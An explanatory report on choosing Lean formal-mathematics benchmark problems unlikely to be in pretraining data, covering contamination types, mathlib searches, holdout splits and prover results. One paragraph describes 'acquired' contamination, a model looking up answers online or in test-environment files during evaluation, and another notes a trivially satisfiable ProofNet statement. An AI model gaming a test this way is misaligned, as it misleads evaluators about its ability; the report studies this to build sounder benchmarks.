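# Choosing benchmark problems that are unlikely to be in a model's pretraining data

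## How test problems end up in training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to score AI models. They treat the score as a measure of ability, so they expect a model that solves 60 of 100 unfamiliar algebra problems to solve about 60% of similar ones. The score is no longer a reliable measure if the model trained on the test problems, because it may be reproducing text instead of solving them. Researchers call this exposure train-test overlap, or contamination. It includes exposure to the test problem itself, its solution, or any other training material that gives the answer away. Language models now train on a large part of the public internet, so benchmark designers have to check where else each problem appears before using it.

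### What a pretraining corpus contains

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe the public internet as the standard source of this text and put modern corpora at trillions of tokens. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, regularly crawls and archives billions of web pages. Developers also add sources they value more per page. Even the Common Pile, which is limited to public-domain and openly licensed text, draws on 30 of them, including research papers, Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, source code, and a catalog of more than 3,000 open textbooks.

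The same mathematics exercise can appear in a textbook, a student's posted solution, a request for a hint on Stack Exchange, and a lecturer's problem sheet. Once it becomes a benchmark item, the benchmark's files add another copy. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists the usual routes into training data: crawlers pick up the benchmark's repository; blog posts, teaching material and solution write-ups preserve the problem in another form; developers fine-tune on question sets that resemble the benchmark; and some developers deliberately include the items to climb a leaderboard.

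Reddy and Karmakar also estimated how much of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, is on the web. They ran a web search for each of 513 sampled questions and flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five result snippets and the snippets also contained the correct answer. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. Because they searched the web rather than a model's training corpus, this figure could understate or overstate contamination. The search misses paraphrased copies, and a page that is online today may never have been used in training.

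The proof-pile, a collection of mathematical text from 2023, is small enough to take in at a glance, unlike most corpora. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023, *ProofNet*) assembled it alongside their ProofNet benchmark of undergraduate mathematics and used it to further train pretrained models. Its sources are of kinds also found in general corpora.

| Source | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Mathematics papers on arXiv | 4.9 billion |
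| Stack Exchange sites | 0.3 billion |
| Formal mathematics libraries | 59 million |
| ProofWiki and Wikipedia mathematics articles | 6.6 million |
| Open-source books | 6.5 million |
| MATH, a collection of competition problems | 0.9 million |

The rows add up to about 5.3 billion tokens, although the paper's text gives 8 billion. Research papers make up over nine tenths of the total. The smallest row is MATH, which is itself a benchmark dataset. Developers often include benchmark material in training data deliberately. Formal libraries make up about 1% of the total.

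### Lean, mathlib and autoformalization

Informal mathematics is ordinary mathematical writing, in which the reader fills small gaps and judges whether the argument holds. Formal mathematics consists of definitions, statements and proofs written as code, in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step and reject any proof with a gap. Lean's large public library, mathlib, collects definitions and proved theorems for others to build on. Azerbayev and colleagues drew 90,530 statements from it in 2023. There is now much more public Lean code outside the library. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) started from 832 public repositories that formalize research-level mathematics and kept 171 after an audit for problems such as incomplete code and misstated results.

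Autoformalization is the machine translation of informal mathematics into formal code. Language models did this poorly when the ProofNet benchmark appeared. OpenAI's Code-davinci-002 translated 13.4% of its statements correctly, and 16.1% when Azerbayev and colleagues added related mathlib statements to the prompt. Researchers have since moved on to formalizing whole research topics. *ProofLoom* (2026), on autoformalizing stochastic optimization, reports a collection of about 490,000 lines of Lean, of which about 415,000 were selected for release. Code released on that scale can end up in the next crawl for training data.

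Whether a model was pretrained on Lean code depends on decisions its developer may have made without considering Lean. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents one current corpus in detail, Dolma 3 Mix, which holds 5.93 trillion tokens. It is the main pretraining corpus for the Olmo 3 family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data as well as its models. Ordinary web pages make up 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, GitHub code 6.9%, web pages that teach mathematics 2.6%, arXiv papers 0.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

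As far as the documentation shows, Lean is not among the programming languages in that corpus. The GitHub portion comes from Stack-Edu, a selection from The Stack v2, which covers more than 600 programming languages according to *Common Corpus* (2025). Kandpal and colleagues, who followed Stack-Edu's filtering procedure, list the 15 languages that it keeps, from Python to shell scripts, and Lean is missing. Fragments of Lean can still enter through web pages and papers that quote it. By contrast, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 11.8 billion tokens of "Math proofs code" in the institute's previous corpus, taken from the successor to the proof-pile. Two consecutive corpora from one laboratory therefore differ in the source that matters most for a Lean benchmark, and a benchmark author who knew only the model's name could not tell which corpus included it.

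### The four parts of an item

An item in a formal mathematics benchmark can have an informal statement, an informal proof, a formal statement and a formal proof. Each can be in the training data without the others.

The informal statement of one of ProofNet's 371 items is that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for at least one prime factor *p* of 312. (A Sylow *p*-subgroup is one whose size is the highest power of *p* that divides the size of the group.) An informal proof takes three lines. Since 312 = 2³ · 3 · 13, the number of Sylow 13-subgroups must divide 24 and leave remainder 1 when divided by 13. Only 1 does both, and a Sylow subgroup that is the only one for its prime is normal. The formal statement expresses the same claim in a few lines of Lean, and a formal proof would be further Lean code proving it. ProofNet contains no formal proofs, so a model has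 to write that code itself.

These parts come from different sources. Azerbayev and colleagues took most of the problems from popular textbooks and adapted most of the informal proofs from online solution manuals, while annotators who knew Lean wrote the formal statements. The parts sometimes don't match. For example, the informal proof printed beside this item in the paper is about a group of order 351, and it factors that number wrongly. The informal half of such an exercise may therefore appear many times on the web while nobody has ever published the formal half.

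How much a leaked part of a problem helps a model depends on what the model has to produce. Azerbayev and colleagues designed ProofNet to support the tasks below.

| Task | The model receives | The model must produce | Overlap that does most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proving | Formal statement | Formal proof | Formal proof, then informal proof |
| Informal proving | Informal statement | Informal proof | Informal proof |
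| Translating a statement into Lean | Informal statement | Formal statement | Formal statement |
| Translating a statement out of Lean | Formal statement | Informal statement | Informal statement |
| Translating a proof into Lean | Both statements and the informal proof | Formal proof | Formal proof |

A formal statement that appears in training data without its proof does little harm to a proving test, since the model is given the statement anyway. In a translation test, however, that statement is the complete answer. An informal proof contains the idea of a formal proof but none of the code, so it helps more when the model finds the idea harder than the code. In 2023, when models struggled to write valid Lean, knowing the idea helped them little. Models that write Lean fluently probably gain more from it.

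Developers now also translate informal mathematics into formal statements in bulk, so a problem that exists on the web only in English can end up with a Lean version in a training set that the benchmark's author has never seen. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA took 580,000 theorems from three online mathematics communities (AoPS, Math StackExchange and MathOverflow) and autoformalized them into 550,000 Lean statements for the fine-tuning stage that follows pretraining. After filtering, 300,000 examples with proofs remained.

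### Five kinds of contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by what the leaked information is about and when it reaches the model, rather than by which part of an item leaks, the distinction used so far. It describes five kinds, ordered so that the usual remedy for each kind does not fix the next.

*Direct* contamination means that the training data contains the test item itself in any form, such as a paraphrase or translation. In the simplest case, a crawler copies a benchmark's public repository, including the answers.

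*Derivative* contamination occurs when the benchmark never leaked but its source material is in the training corpus. Suppose a university keeps its test secret but took the problems from a textbook whose solutions students have posted online. Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from direct contamination by asking whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. It would have in the case of the copied repository, but not in the case of the textbook, so keeping a test set unpublished protects only against direct contamination.

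*Temporal* contamination happens when the answer to a problem becomes known after the problem was written but before the model's training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. For example, if a benchmark includes an open conjecture and someone later publishes a proof, a model trained on text written after that can recall the result, even though neither the benchmark nor its original sources contained the answer.

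*Distributional* contamination occurs when the training data holds so many problems of one pattern that a new problem of that pattern no longer tests what its author intended. A newly written exercise about a group of order 260 may appear on no website, but a model trained on hundreds of Sylow exercises can repeat the count above with new numbers. This kind of contamination is the hardest to define, because students also learn the method by working through examples, which nobody considers cheating. Angulo and colleagues accept that what counts as contamination depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure, and they set no threshold. They ask evaluators to choose in advance some changes that don't affect the required skill, such as new names and numbers, and to report scores on both the original and the changed items.

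NVIDIA generated synthetic pretraining questions for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from the training portions of many public benchmarks, but not the test portions, to capture the benchmarks' "task structure, domain, difficulty, and answer format". In a trial run, adding this data raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, while the average mathematics score rose only from 87.6 to 87.9. Some of the gain on GPQA may well come from scientific knowledge and some from familiarity with the format, but it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

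*Acquired* contamination happens during the evaluation. A model with web access can search for a problem and find the benchmark's answer page, or it can look through the test environment's files and find the solution in an old version. No choice of problems can rule this out because it depends on how the test is run, although a model can't look up an answer that was never published.

### Cleaning the corpus or choosing the items

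A model's developer can reduce the overlap between training data and a benchmark by removing test material from the data, or the benchmark's author can pick problems that are unlikely to be there.

Cleaning usually means searching the training data for runs of text it shares with the benchmarks. For *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, the developers indexed the solutions of the benchmarks they planned to use and deleted every training file that shared 13 consecutive tokens with any of them. That removed 907 files and left a training set of 258,484 documents. The method takes little compute and catches copies, but it is much less effective against rewritten material. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that paraphrases, solution fragments, discussions and synthetic variants can remain after exact copies are gone.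 Mathematics is especially exposed because renaming two variables can break every matching run in a short proof without changing the argument.

Even open and careful developers can contaminate their training data. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) document each source in their corpus of roughly 27 trillion tokens. The corpus includes paraphrased training portions of 25 standard benchmarks, and they had to disclose a contamination incident in four of the paraphrased sets.

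Benchmark authors can ask developers to remove test problems from training data, but they can seldom check whether this was done. Many developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, without the text it was trained on. *From Tokens To Agents* notes that "open weights does not mean open data". Angulo and colleagues conclude that no independent practitioner can verify the pretraining corpus of a closed model, so their disclosure form for benchmark scores accepts "unknown" as an answer. An open corpus such as Dolma 3 Mix lets an author search for a problem before adopting it, but the result applies to only one family of models.

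Even if every corpus were public, an author could not check problems against the training data of future models, which the benchmark is also meant to test. A developer can filter out a benchmark only after it exists. Azerbayev and colleagues could not inspect the corpora of 2026 when they chose their problems in 2023, but they could look at mathlib, which they knew crawlers collected, and leave out what was already there or seemed likely to be added. Authors who select problems this way rely on facts they can establish without the developer's help, such as whether a public library contains a theorem, when a problem first appeared, or who wrote it. They use these facts as proxies for the contents of a corpus they cannot see.

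## Leaving out statements that are already in a formal library

When choosing the 371 items in ProofNet, Azerbayev and colleagues left out "statements that are in mathlib or are likely to be added to mathlib". They did this because training text gathered from the internet includes mathlib, where a model may have seen a theorem's formal statement and formal proof side by side. They followed the same rule for the first version of the benchmark, a set of 297 statements they presented at a workshop in 2022.

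The rule also keeps the benchmark from measuring library search instead of proving. ProofNet's Lean statements build on mathlib, so a proof can cite any theorem in the library. If a benchmark problem is itself one of those theorems, a model with a search tool only has to find and cite it, even if the theorem wasn't in its training data.

Two other criteria narrow the choice further. Self-containment limits items to results that undergraduates commonly learn. Naturality of formalization excludes word problems, exercises that ask for an unknown quantity, and subjects that mathlib covered poorly at the time, such as Euclidean geometry and combinatorics. Excluding poorly covered subjects makes it harder to find theorems that are not already in mathlib, because the library must cover a subject well enough to supply the definitions, and the better it covers the subject, the fewer theorems it lacks.

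We can check whether a given version of mathlib contains a statement, but we can only predict whether the statement is likely to be added later. Azerbayev and colleagues based their prediction on style, preferring problems that apply general results to specific cases.

### Searching the library for an item

Besides judging a problem by its style, an author can search the library before accepting it. The quickest tool is Loogle, which searches by syntax. It lists the theorems and definitions that match the names of mathlib concepts or the pattern of symbols the author enters.

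Searching mathlib for a statement works if the author knows how mathlib expresses the idea, which is often not how a textbook does. For example, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that mathlib defines limits with filters, a more general notion, instead of the ε–δ definition that students learn. An author who searches for the ε–δ form of a result may find nothing, even though the library has it.

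LeanSearch accepts queries in ordinary English. In *LeanSearch v2*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a plain description of every mathlib declaration. The system compares the query with these descriptions and reorders the 50 closest matches. On 946 queries about 200 declarations, it scored 0.62 on a measure that reaches 1 when the right answers always come first in a list of ten results, and the next-best system scored 0.53. All of these queries had an answer in the library, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a theorem is absent.

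Once the author has written the item's formal statement, its informal wording no longer matters, because Lean's `exact?` tactic searches the library for a single lemma that proves the formal statement as it stands.

In *LeanDojo*, Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) tested ReProver, a prover trained on mathlib proofs, on 349 ProofNet theorems, and it proved 48 of them (13.8%). One of these states that the nonzero elements of a finite field multiply to −1. ReProver's entire proof is the name of a mathlib lemma with the same content. Another states that every subgroup of a solvable group is solvable. ReProver didn't need to name a lemma for this one, because mathlib registers the fact among those that Lean applies automatically. At least these two items were therefore in the library in the year of ProofNet's release, despite the rule against including such statements.

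Yang and colleagues don't count how many of the 48 proofs consist of a single citation, so we can't tell from their results how much of ProofNet violates the benchmark's own rule. The 13.8% figure can't replace that count, because some of the 48 proofs take several real steps and a stronger search might find library lemmas that ReProver missed.

A single-lemma search such as `exact?` fails when the library has the theorem in a slightly different form. For example, one ProofNet item is the theorem that every compact metric space has a countable base. Mathlib's lemma provides a countable base with one additional property, so `exact?` would miss it, although a person would say that the library already contains the item. ReProver proved the item in two lines by taking the lemma's conclusion apart and dropping the extra property.

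The author therefore also has to ask whether a more general library theorem gives the item almost at once. This is the hardest check to do well. Gao and colleagues give the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible over the integers for every prime *p*. The usual proof substitutes x + 1 for x and applies Eisenstein's criterion, a standard test for irreducibility. Mathlib offers a shortcut through the cyclotomic polynomials Φₙ, using three lemmas from distant parts of the library:

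- (1 + x + … + xⁿ⁻¹)(x − 1) = xⁿ − 1, so the quotient is a sum of powers of x.
- Φₚ = 1 + x + … + xᵖ⁻¹ for prime *p*, so that sum is a cyclotomic polynomial.
- Φₙ is irreducible over the integers for every n > 0, which finishes the proof.

The word "cyclotomic" doesn't appear in the problem, so searching by symbols or by meaning doesn't lead there directly. Gao and colleagues built a slower mode of LeanSearch for such cases. It sketches a proof, searches for a result to support each step, and revises the sketch if the library can't support it. On 69 research-level theorems, its first ten suggestions included 46.1% of the groups of lemmas that experts had marked as needed, so an author using it would still miss more than half. Systems that suggest lemmas one proof step at a time found at most 9.3%.

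Another option is to give the item to a strong prover with access to the library and read the proof. If the proof is a few lines long and only applies one cited theorem, the item is a corollary of the library. The benchmark's author still has to decide which items to exclude, since every exercise follows from library theorems in some sense. The exercise about groups of order 312 relies on Sylow's theorems, as its textbook intended, but in the irreducibility exercise the library theorem replaces the argument that the student was supposed to find.

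All of these checks cover only mathlib, so they miss public Lean code outside it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 53 collaborative formalization projects while building DAPS, a program that suggests library lemmas for a proof. The projects contain 3,805 definitions and results, of which 2,728 have a Lean version, and many of these are not in mathlib.

### When the library catches up

Exercise 2.28 in Walter Rudin's *Principles of Mathematical Analysis*, a ProofNet item, shows how an item can pass every search and still be a poor choice. It asks for a proof that, in a separable metric space, any closed set consists of a perfect set, which may be empty, and at most countably many other points. A perfect set is a closed set in which every point is a limit of other points of the set. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 together with the whole numbers from 2 up is a closed set of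 real numbers. The interval is the perfect set, and the whole numbers are the countable set.

According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet first came out, so ProofNet's annotators wrote the definition into the formal statement: a closed set that equals its set of cluster points. An author searching mathlib for the theorem at that time would have found nothing under "perfect", and a search for a single lemma would also have failed. The item satisfied the first half of ProofNet's rule.

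The exercise should have been left out even before mathlib contained it. It is the Cantor–Bendixson theorem, a named result that other theorems build on, so it was always likely to be added to a library meant to cover topology. Mathlib now has both the theorem and the definition it uses. Its version covers closed subsets of any second-countable space, which includes all separable metric spaces. This generality is typical of mathlib, so a search for a single lemma that matches the exercise may still miss the theorem, but an author who looks for a more general result would find it.

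A later edition of the benchmark, ProofNet#, replaced the spelled-out condition with mathlib's new definition. The two versions are interchangeable on paper, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that in Lean they must be proved equivalent before one can replace the other. The newer version also lets a prover use many more library results about perfect sets. The exercise is therefore closer to the library in ProofNet# than in the original, and a model could solve this version but fail the earlier one.

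A shorter exercise was left out for the same reason. If *x* is nilpotent, meaning that some power xⁿ is 0, then 1 + x has a multiplicative inverse. The inverse is 1 − x + x² − …, a sum that stops because the higher powers vanish. This is a common exercise in algebra textbooks, but other proofs need the result, so mathlib has it too. Useful lemmas often start as exercises, so a problem's place at the end of a chapter is little help in predicting whether mathlib will include it.

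Evaluators often fix one version of mathlib so that a benchmark's statements keep compiling. This prevents a model from using a theorem that was added to the library later, but the model may still have trained on that theorem's proof. An author should therefore record which version they searched and repeat the search on the current version before testing newer models.

### Why holding out library theorems is no substitute

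Mathlib's theorems come with statements and proofs that Lean has already checked, so testing on some of them saves the effort of finding new problems. Keeping those theorems out of the training data works only if the experimenter controls all of the training, because the data for a model pretrained on the web may include the whole library. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for GPT-4, since many of the proofs in their test were on GitHub before its training cutoff of September 2021.

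Even an experimenter who controls all of the training can leak test answers into the training set, because libraries tend to contain groups of similar theorems. Yang and colleagues give an example from mathlib's file on quaternions, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters. Each quaternion a has a conjugate, written a\*, and (a\*)\* = a. One lemma states that (ab)\* = b\*a\*. The next two state that (a\*b)\* = b\*a and that (ab\*)\* = ba\*. These two have the same one-line proof, which applies the first lemma and then cancels the double conjugate. If a random split puts one of them in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can solve the test theorem by copying the proof.

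To prevent this, Yang and colleagues split their 98,734 mathlib theorems a second way, called novel_premises. Every test proof in this split cites at least one premise, meaning a lemma or definition, that no training proof cites. Both quaternion proofs cite the lemma about products, so if one is in the training set, that lemma cannot count as the new premise for the other. Each split has 2,000 test theorems, and each prover had one attempt of up to ten minutes per theorem.

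| Prover | Random split | novel_premises split |
|---|---|---|
| tidy, a mathlib tactic that follows fixed heuristics | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without library search | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

ReProver's score fell by about half. Yang and colleagues conclude that random splits had led earlier papers to overestimate their provers. That is probably right, but the size of the drop doesn't measure memorization. The score of Tidy, which isn't trained on data, fell by more than three quarters, so the theorems in the second split must themselves be harder. One likely reason is that the second split, unlike the random one, excludes by design theorems whose proofs cite no premises, many of which are easy.

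Chen and colleagues held out whole source files instead, which keeps most families of neighboring theorems together. They measured how well programs pick out useful premises, not how well they prove theorems. Each program suggested 16 premises for each of 1,000 theorems. DAPS found 78.7% of the premises in the actual proofs when the theorems came from held-out files, compared with 66.0% when theorems were held out at random. LeanHammer, an earlier program, also did better on held-out files, finding 67.3% compared with 61.1%.

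If the stricter holdout had only removed leaked answers, one would expect the opposite. However, the share of suggestions that were correct fell from 37.6% to 32.5% for DAPS and from 35.6% to 28.0% for LeanHammer. Both changes would make sense if proofs in the held-out files use fewer premises, because 16 suggestions would then cover a larger share of those premises but also include more wrong ones. As with the LeanDojo splits, the two test sets differ in more than how much they leak.

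### Where newer benchmarks draw the line

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses theorems further from mathlib than ProofNet's. Its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced sources, mostly lecture notes from MIT's open courses. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues chose theorems beyond mathlib's direct coverage, so that a model would have to build the missing theory instead of finding an existing theorem. They also wanted mathlib to have enough related material for a model to make progress within a limited budget. Experts with at least a PhD wrote the formal statements and any definitions that mathlib lacked, and other experts reviewed them. The models could search mathlib with Loogle, test their code in Lean and spend up to $200 per task, but had no internet access.

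| Model | Tasks solved (of 341) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44.0% |

To see how far the tasks are from mathlib, Arnal and colleagues examined the 281 solutions by GPT-6 Astra, counting only code that the final proof depends on and excluding abandoned attempts. Of these solutions, 92.9% used auxiliary lemmas the model wrote itself, and 73.3% introduced new definitions. The median solution had 300 lines of proof code, and across all solutions, these lemmas and definitions made up 94% of the code.

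The statements are closer to the library. In the median solved task, 65.0% of the constants (named definitions and functions) that appear directly in the target statement come from mathlib. A theorem can therefore be easy to state in mathlib's terms and still need hundreds of lines of new theory to prove. ProofNet also looked for this gap in coverage, but in much less advanced mathematics.

These figures are a limited measure of distance. They cover only the tasks that one model solved and leave out the 60 it failed. A model may also write its own lemma because it didn't find the one in the library, and Gao and colleagues note that capable agents often make up for weak search in this way. The 92.9% shows how often Astra built something, so it may include cases where mathlib already had what Astra built.

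Some tasks may also be closer to the library than Arnal and colleagues intended. Twenty of Astra's solutions used no lemmas or definitions of its own. In a separate trial, GPT-5.6 Sol had one attempt, without tools, at each of the 230 tasks that have only one proof to fill in, and it solved six. Two of the six were the Riesz representation theorem and the equivalence of norms on a finite-dimensional space, which are so standard that a mature library probably contains them in some form. A benchmark author could run a similar trial and recheck any item that the model solves.

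In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) collected 18,757 theorems with proofs from mathlib and CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, for a dataset called LoCoBench. They use all of these theorems for training and none for testing, which is consistent with ProofNet's rule. They explain that both libraries are public and widely copied, so most language models have probably trained on them. A model asked to formalize one of these theorems could recall the Lean code instead of working it out.

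The test uses 771 theorems that have no known public Lean version. Seventy-one come from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic that neither Lean library covers. The other 700 come from the library of Mizar, an older proof checker with its own formal language. A language model translated the Mizar theorems and proofs into English, and the systems under test had to write a Lean statement and proof from the English.

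Using another proof checker's library is an efficient way to apply ProofNet's rule because it supplies thousands of theorems that a computer has already checked. But the Mizar proofs and the journal articles based on them are public, so a model's pretraining data may include the arguments even if it doesn't include them in Lean. Mizar articles aim to develop self-contained theories, while mathlib aims to collect broadly reusable results, and Jana and colleagues infer from this difference that mathlib lacks these theorems. This is a reasonable general argument, but some of the 700 could still follow quickly from a more general mathlib theorem.

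The coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, wrote Lean code that compiled for 92.2% of the theorems in the test within four attempts, but produced a complete proof of the right theorem for only 41.9%. AIProver, which Jana and colleagues trained, reached 36.7% alone and 79.8% when Claude Code used it as an assistant. The main results include no scores on mathlib theorems for comparison, so they don't show how much recall would have raised these numbers. Proof length would also complicate such a comparison, because the median proof in the test has 708 words in English, compared with 159 for the theorems from the Lean libraries and 91 for ProofNet.

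Problems from outside the library also lack its checked Lean statements. Somebody has to write new ones, and Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the English one. ReProver's new proofs, which Yang and colleagues contributed to ProofNet, helped reveal errors in the formal statements of seven theorems. Arnal and colleagues paid for expert review. Jana and colleagues had no reference statements in Lean, so they asked two language models to compare each answer with the Mizar original and with the English text, and accepted it only if all four comparisons succeeded. Problems from outside the library are less likely to be in the training data but more likely to contain unnoticed mistakes.

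## Preferring applications of general results to theory-building theorems

Azerbayev and colleagues used style to judge which statements mathlib might add later, contrasting applications of general results with the abstract, "theory-building" theorems that make up the library.

The maintainers of a formal library state each theorem as generally as they can, so that it serves as many later proofs as possible. A theorem about all finite groups already covers groups with 312 elements. A separate theorem about those groups would add code to maintain, and hardly any other proof would cite it. Such a theorem is therefore likely to stay out of the library however much the library grows.

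Theory-building theorems and application problems differ in purpose more than in difficulty. Later proofs cite a theory-building theorem, even if it takes one line to prove. Other results usually don't depend on an application problem, but it can still be hard. ProofNet's problems range from direct uses of a definition to some that Azerbayev and colleagues describe as needing tremendous creativity.

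The first figure in the ProofNet paper compares the two styles by showing a theorem from mathlib beside the exercise about groups of order 312. According to the caption, mathlib favors the most abstract and general formulations, while ProofNet "predominantly" tests whether models can apply them to concrete problems. The qualifier is needed because ProofNet also includes Fermat's little theorem and exercises asking for proofs that A × B and B × A are isomorphic groups, that the intersection of two normal subgroups is normal, and that a quotient of a solvable group is solvable. Other proofs cite all of these facts, so a strict preference for applications would have excluded them.

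### The exercise about groups of order 312

This exercise applies the Sylow theorems, general results that Conrad's *Consequences of the Sylow Theorems* states for every finite group. Suppose a group has pᵏ · m elements, where *p* is a prime that does not divide *m*. The group then has at least one subgroup with pᵏ elements, called a Sylow *p*-subgroup. The number of these subgroups divides *m* and leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*. Any two of them, *P* and *Q*, are conjugate, meaning that gPg⁻¹ = Q for some element *g* of the group.

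By these conditions, a group of order 312 = 2³ · 3 · 13 has exactly one Sylow 13-subgroup, because 1 is the only divisor of 24 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 13. Conjugating this subgroup gives a Sylow 13-subgroup, which must be the same one, so it is normal.

The library supplies the theorems, and the solver has to choose the prime and do the arithmetic. The choice matters because neither 2 nor 3 settles the question. With 2, the theorems allow 1, 3, 13 or 39 subgroups, and with 3 they allow 1, 4, 13 or 52.

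The mismatched proof printed beside the exercise concerns a group of order 351, which it wrongly factors as 3² · 13. The correct factorization is 3³ · 13, so the number of Sylow 13-subgroups must divide 27, not 9. Since 27 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 13, there could be one such subgroup or 27, and the short argument fails.

Aryaman, in *Sylow exercises*, a page of worked solutions to the same textbook section, fills the gap with a further count. If there are 27 Sylow 13-subgroups, they overlap only in the identity, so they contain 27 · 12 = 324 elements of order 13. The remaining 27 elements must form the only Sylow 3-subgroup, which is therefore normal. The textbook's exercise about order 351 comes directly after the one about order 312, so somebody probably attached the neighboring solution by mistake.

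The formal statement requires a natural number *p* and a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup, but it omits the condition that *p* is a prime dividing 312. A prover can therefore choose *p* = 5. Only the identity has an order that is a power of 5, so in mathlib the Sylow 5-subgroup is the trivial subgroup, which is always normal. A model can complete this item without any counting, and doing so wouldn't show that it can apply the Sylow theorems.

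In *Lean benchmarks for modern (opaque) LLMs*, a discussion on the Lean community's Zulip chat server, Rute (2024) guessed that 10–20% of the Lean statements in benchmarks without formal proofs contain mistakes that make them trivially true or false. He gave ProofNet as one example.

### New numbers in an old pattern

Replacing 312 with another number gives a new statement but often the same proof. Aryaman uses the same count for groups of order 200 and 462. Conrad handles orders 20 and 100 together in a two-sentence proof.

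The argument works for every multiple of 13 up to 338. It uses the prime 13 for all 26 of these orders except 182 = 2 · 7 · 13, where 14 Sylow 13-subgroups are possible and counting Sylow 7-subgroups works instead. The first multiple of 13 that needs a further idea is 351. An author could therefore write 26 items with different statements that all test the same step.

Conrad calls questions of this type a popular source of exercises in algebra textbooks, so a model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen many of them. Preferring applications makes it less likely that the training data contains an item's formal proof. It does not reduce distributional overlap and may increase it, because exercises that apply a standard theorem are the ones textbooks repeat with new numbers.

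One remedy is to choose numbers that change the argument. Order 351 is a better choice than 260 for this reason, although the element-counting argument it needs also appears elsewhere. Conrad uses it for groups of order 12, and it solves a ProofNet item about groups of order 56. If a group of order 56 has eight Sylow 7-subgroups, they contain 48 elements of order 7, which leaves room for only one Sylow 2-subgroup. Sorting candidate problems by the argument they need, and keeping one or two of each kind, would reduce this overlap more than comparing their statements.

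Alex Meiburg, replying to Rute in November 2024, considered problems with "big constants", such as computing the 12th homotopy group of the 10-dimensional Hawaiian earring. The ordinary Hawaiian earring is an infinite sequence of shrinking circles that all touch at one point, and the higher-dimensional versions use spheres. A homotopy group describes the essentially different ways to map a sphere of a given dimension into a space. No library would include this case for its own sake, and a model is unlikely to have seen the answer.

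Meiburg himself objected that there may be a routine method for computing all such groups, in which case a model can memorize the method and fill in the constants. He gave a second example from number theory, where students calculate standard quantities for one number field after another. Some families of fields, such as the cubic ones, tend to have a workable formula. If someone adds that formula to mathlib, every benchmark item from that family becomes easy.

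Big constants therefore protect an item only while no general formula is widely available. They are also awkward to use in a benchmark like ProofNet, which excludes exercises that ask for an unknown quantity. The author would have to state the answer and ask for a proof, and knowing the answer may make the problem easier.

### Familiar definitions help with unfamiliar statements

An application problem can be new and still use definitions that a model knows well. ProofNet's formal statements use mathlib's definitions of groups, limits and continuous functions, which appear in thousands of public proofs. Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of familiar definitions in *TaoBench* by giving provers the same exercises written with two different sets of definitions.

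The exercises come from the Lean companion to Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*. Tao builds much of the subject from scratch, starting with his own definition of the natural numbers, whereas Lean users normally take such definitions from mathlib. Taylor and colleagues selected 150 exercises, packaged each with the definitions it needs, and then had GPT-5.1 rewrite each one using only mathlib's definitions. Human annotators judged 108 of the pairs fully equivalent and 31 nearly equivalent, and rewrote the mathlib version of the other 11.

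The specialized provers had 128 attempts at each problem and the general models had eight. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | mathlib's definitions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without written reasoning | 128 | 38.00% | 54.67% | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.33% | 69.33% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.33% | 70.67% | 33.3 |
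| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.00% | 50.00% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.33% | 72.67% | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.00% | 64.67% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.00% | 60.67% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.33% | 70.00% | 22.7 |

The gap averages about 26 percentage points for the specialized provers and about 17 for the general models. GPT-5.1 solved fewer of the mathlib versions than Goedel-Prover-V2-32B but slightly more of the Tao versions, even with far fewer attempts. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the specialized provers have learned to work within mathlib's definitions and transfer poorly to others.

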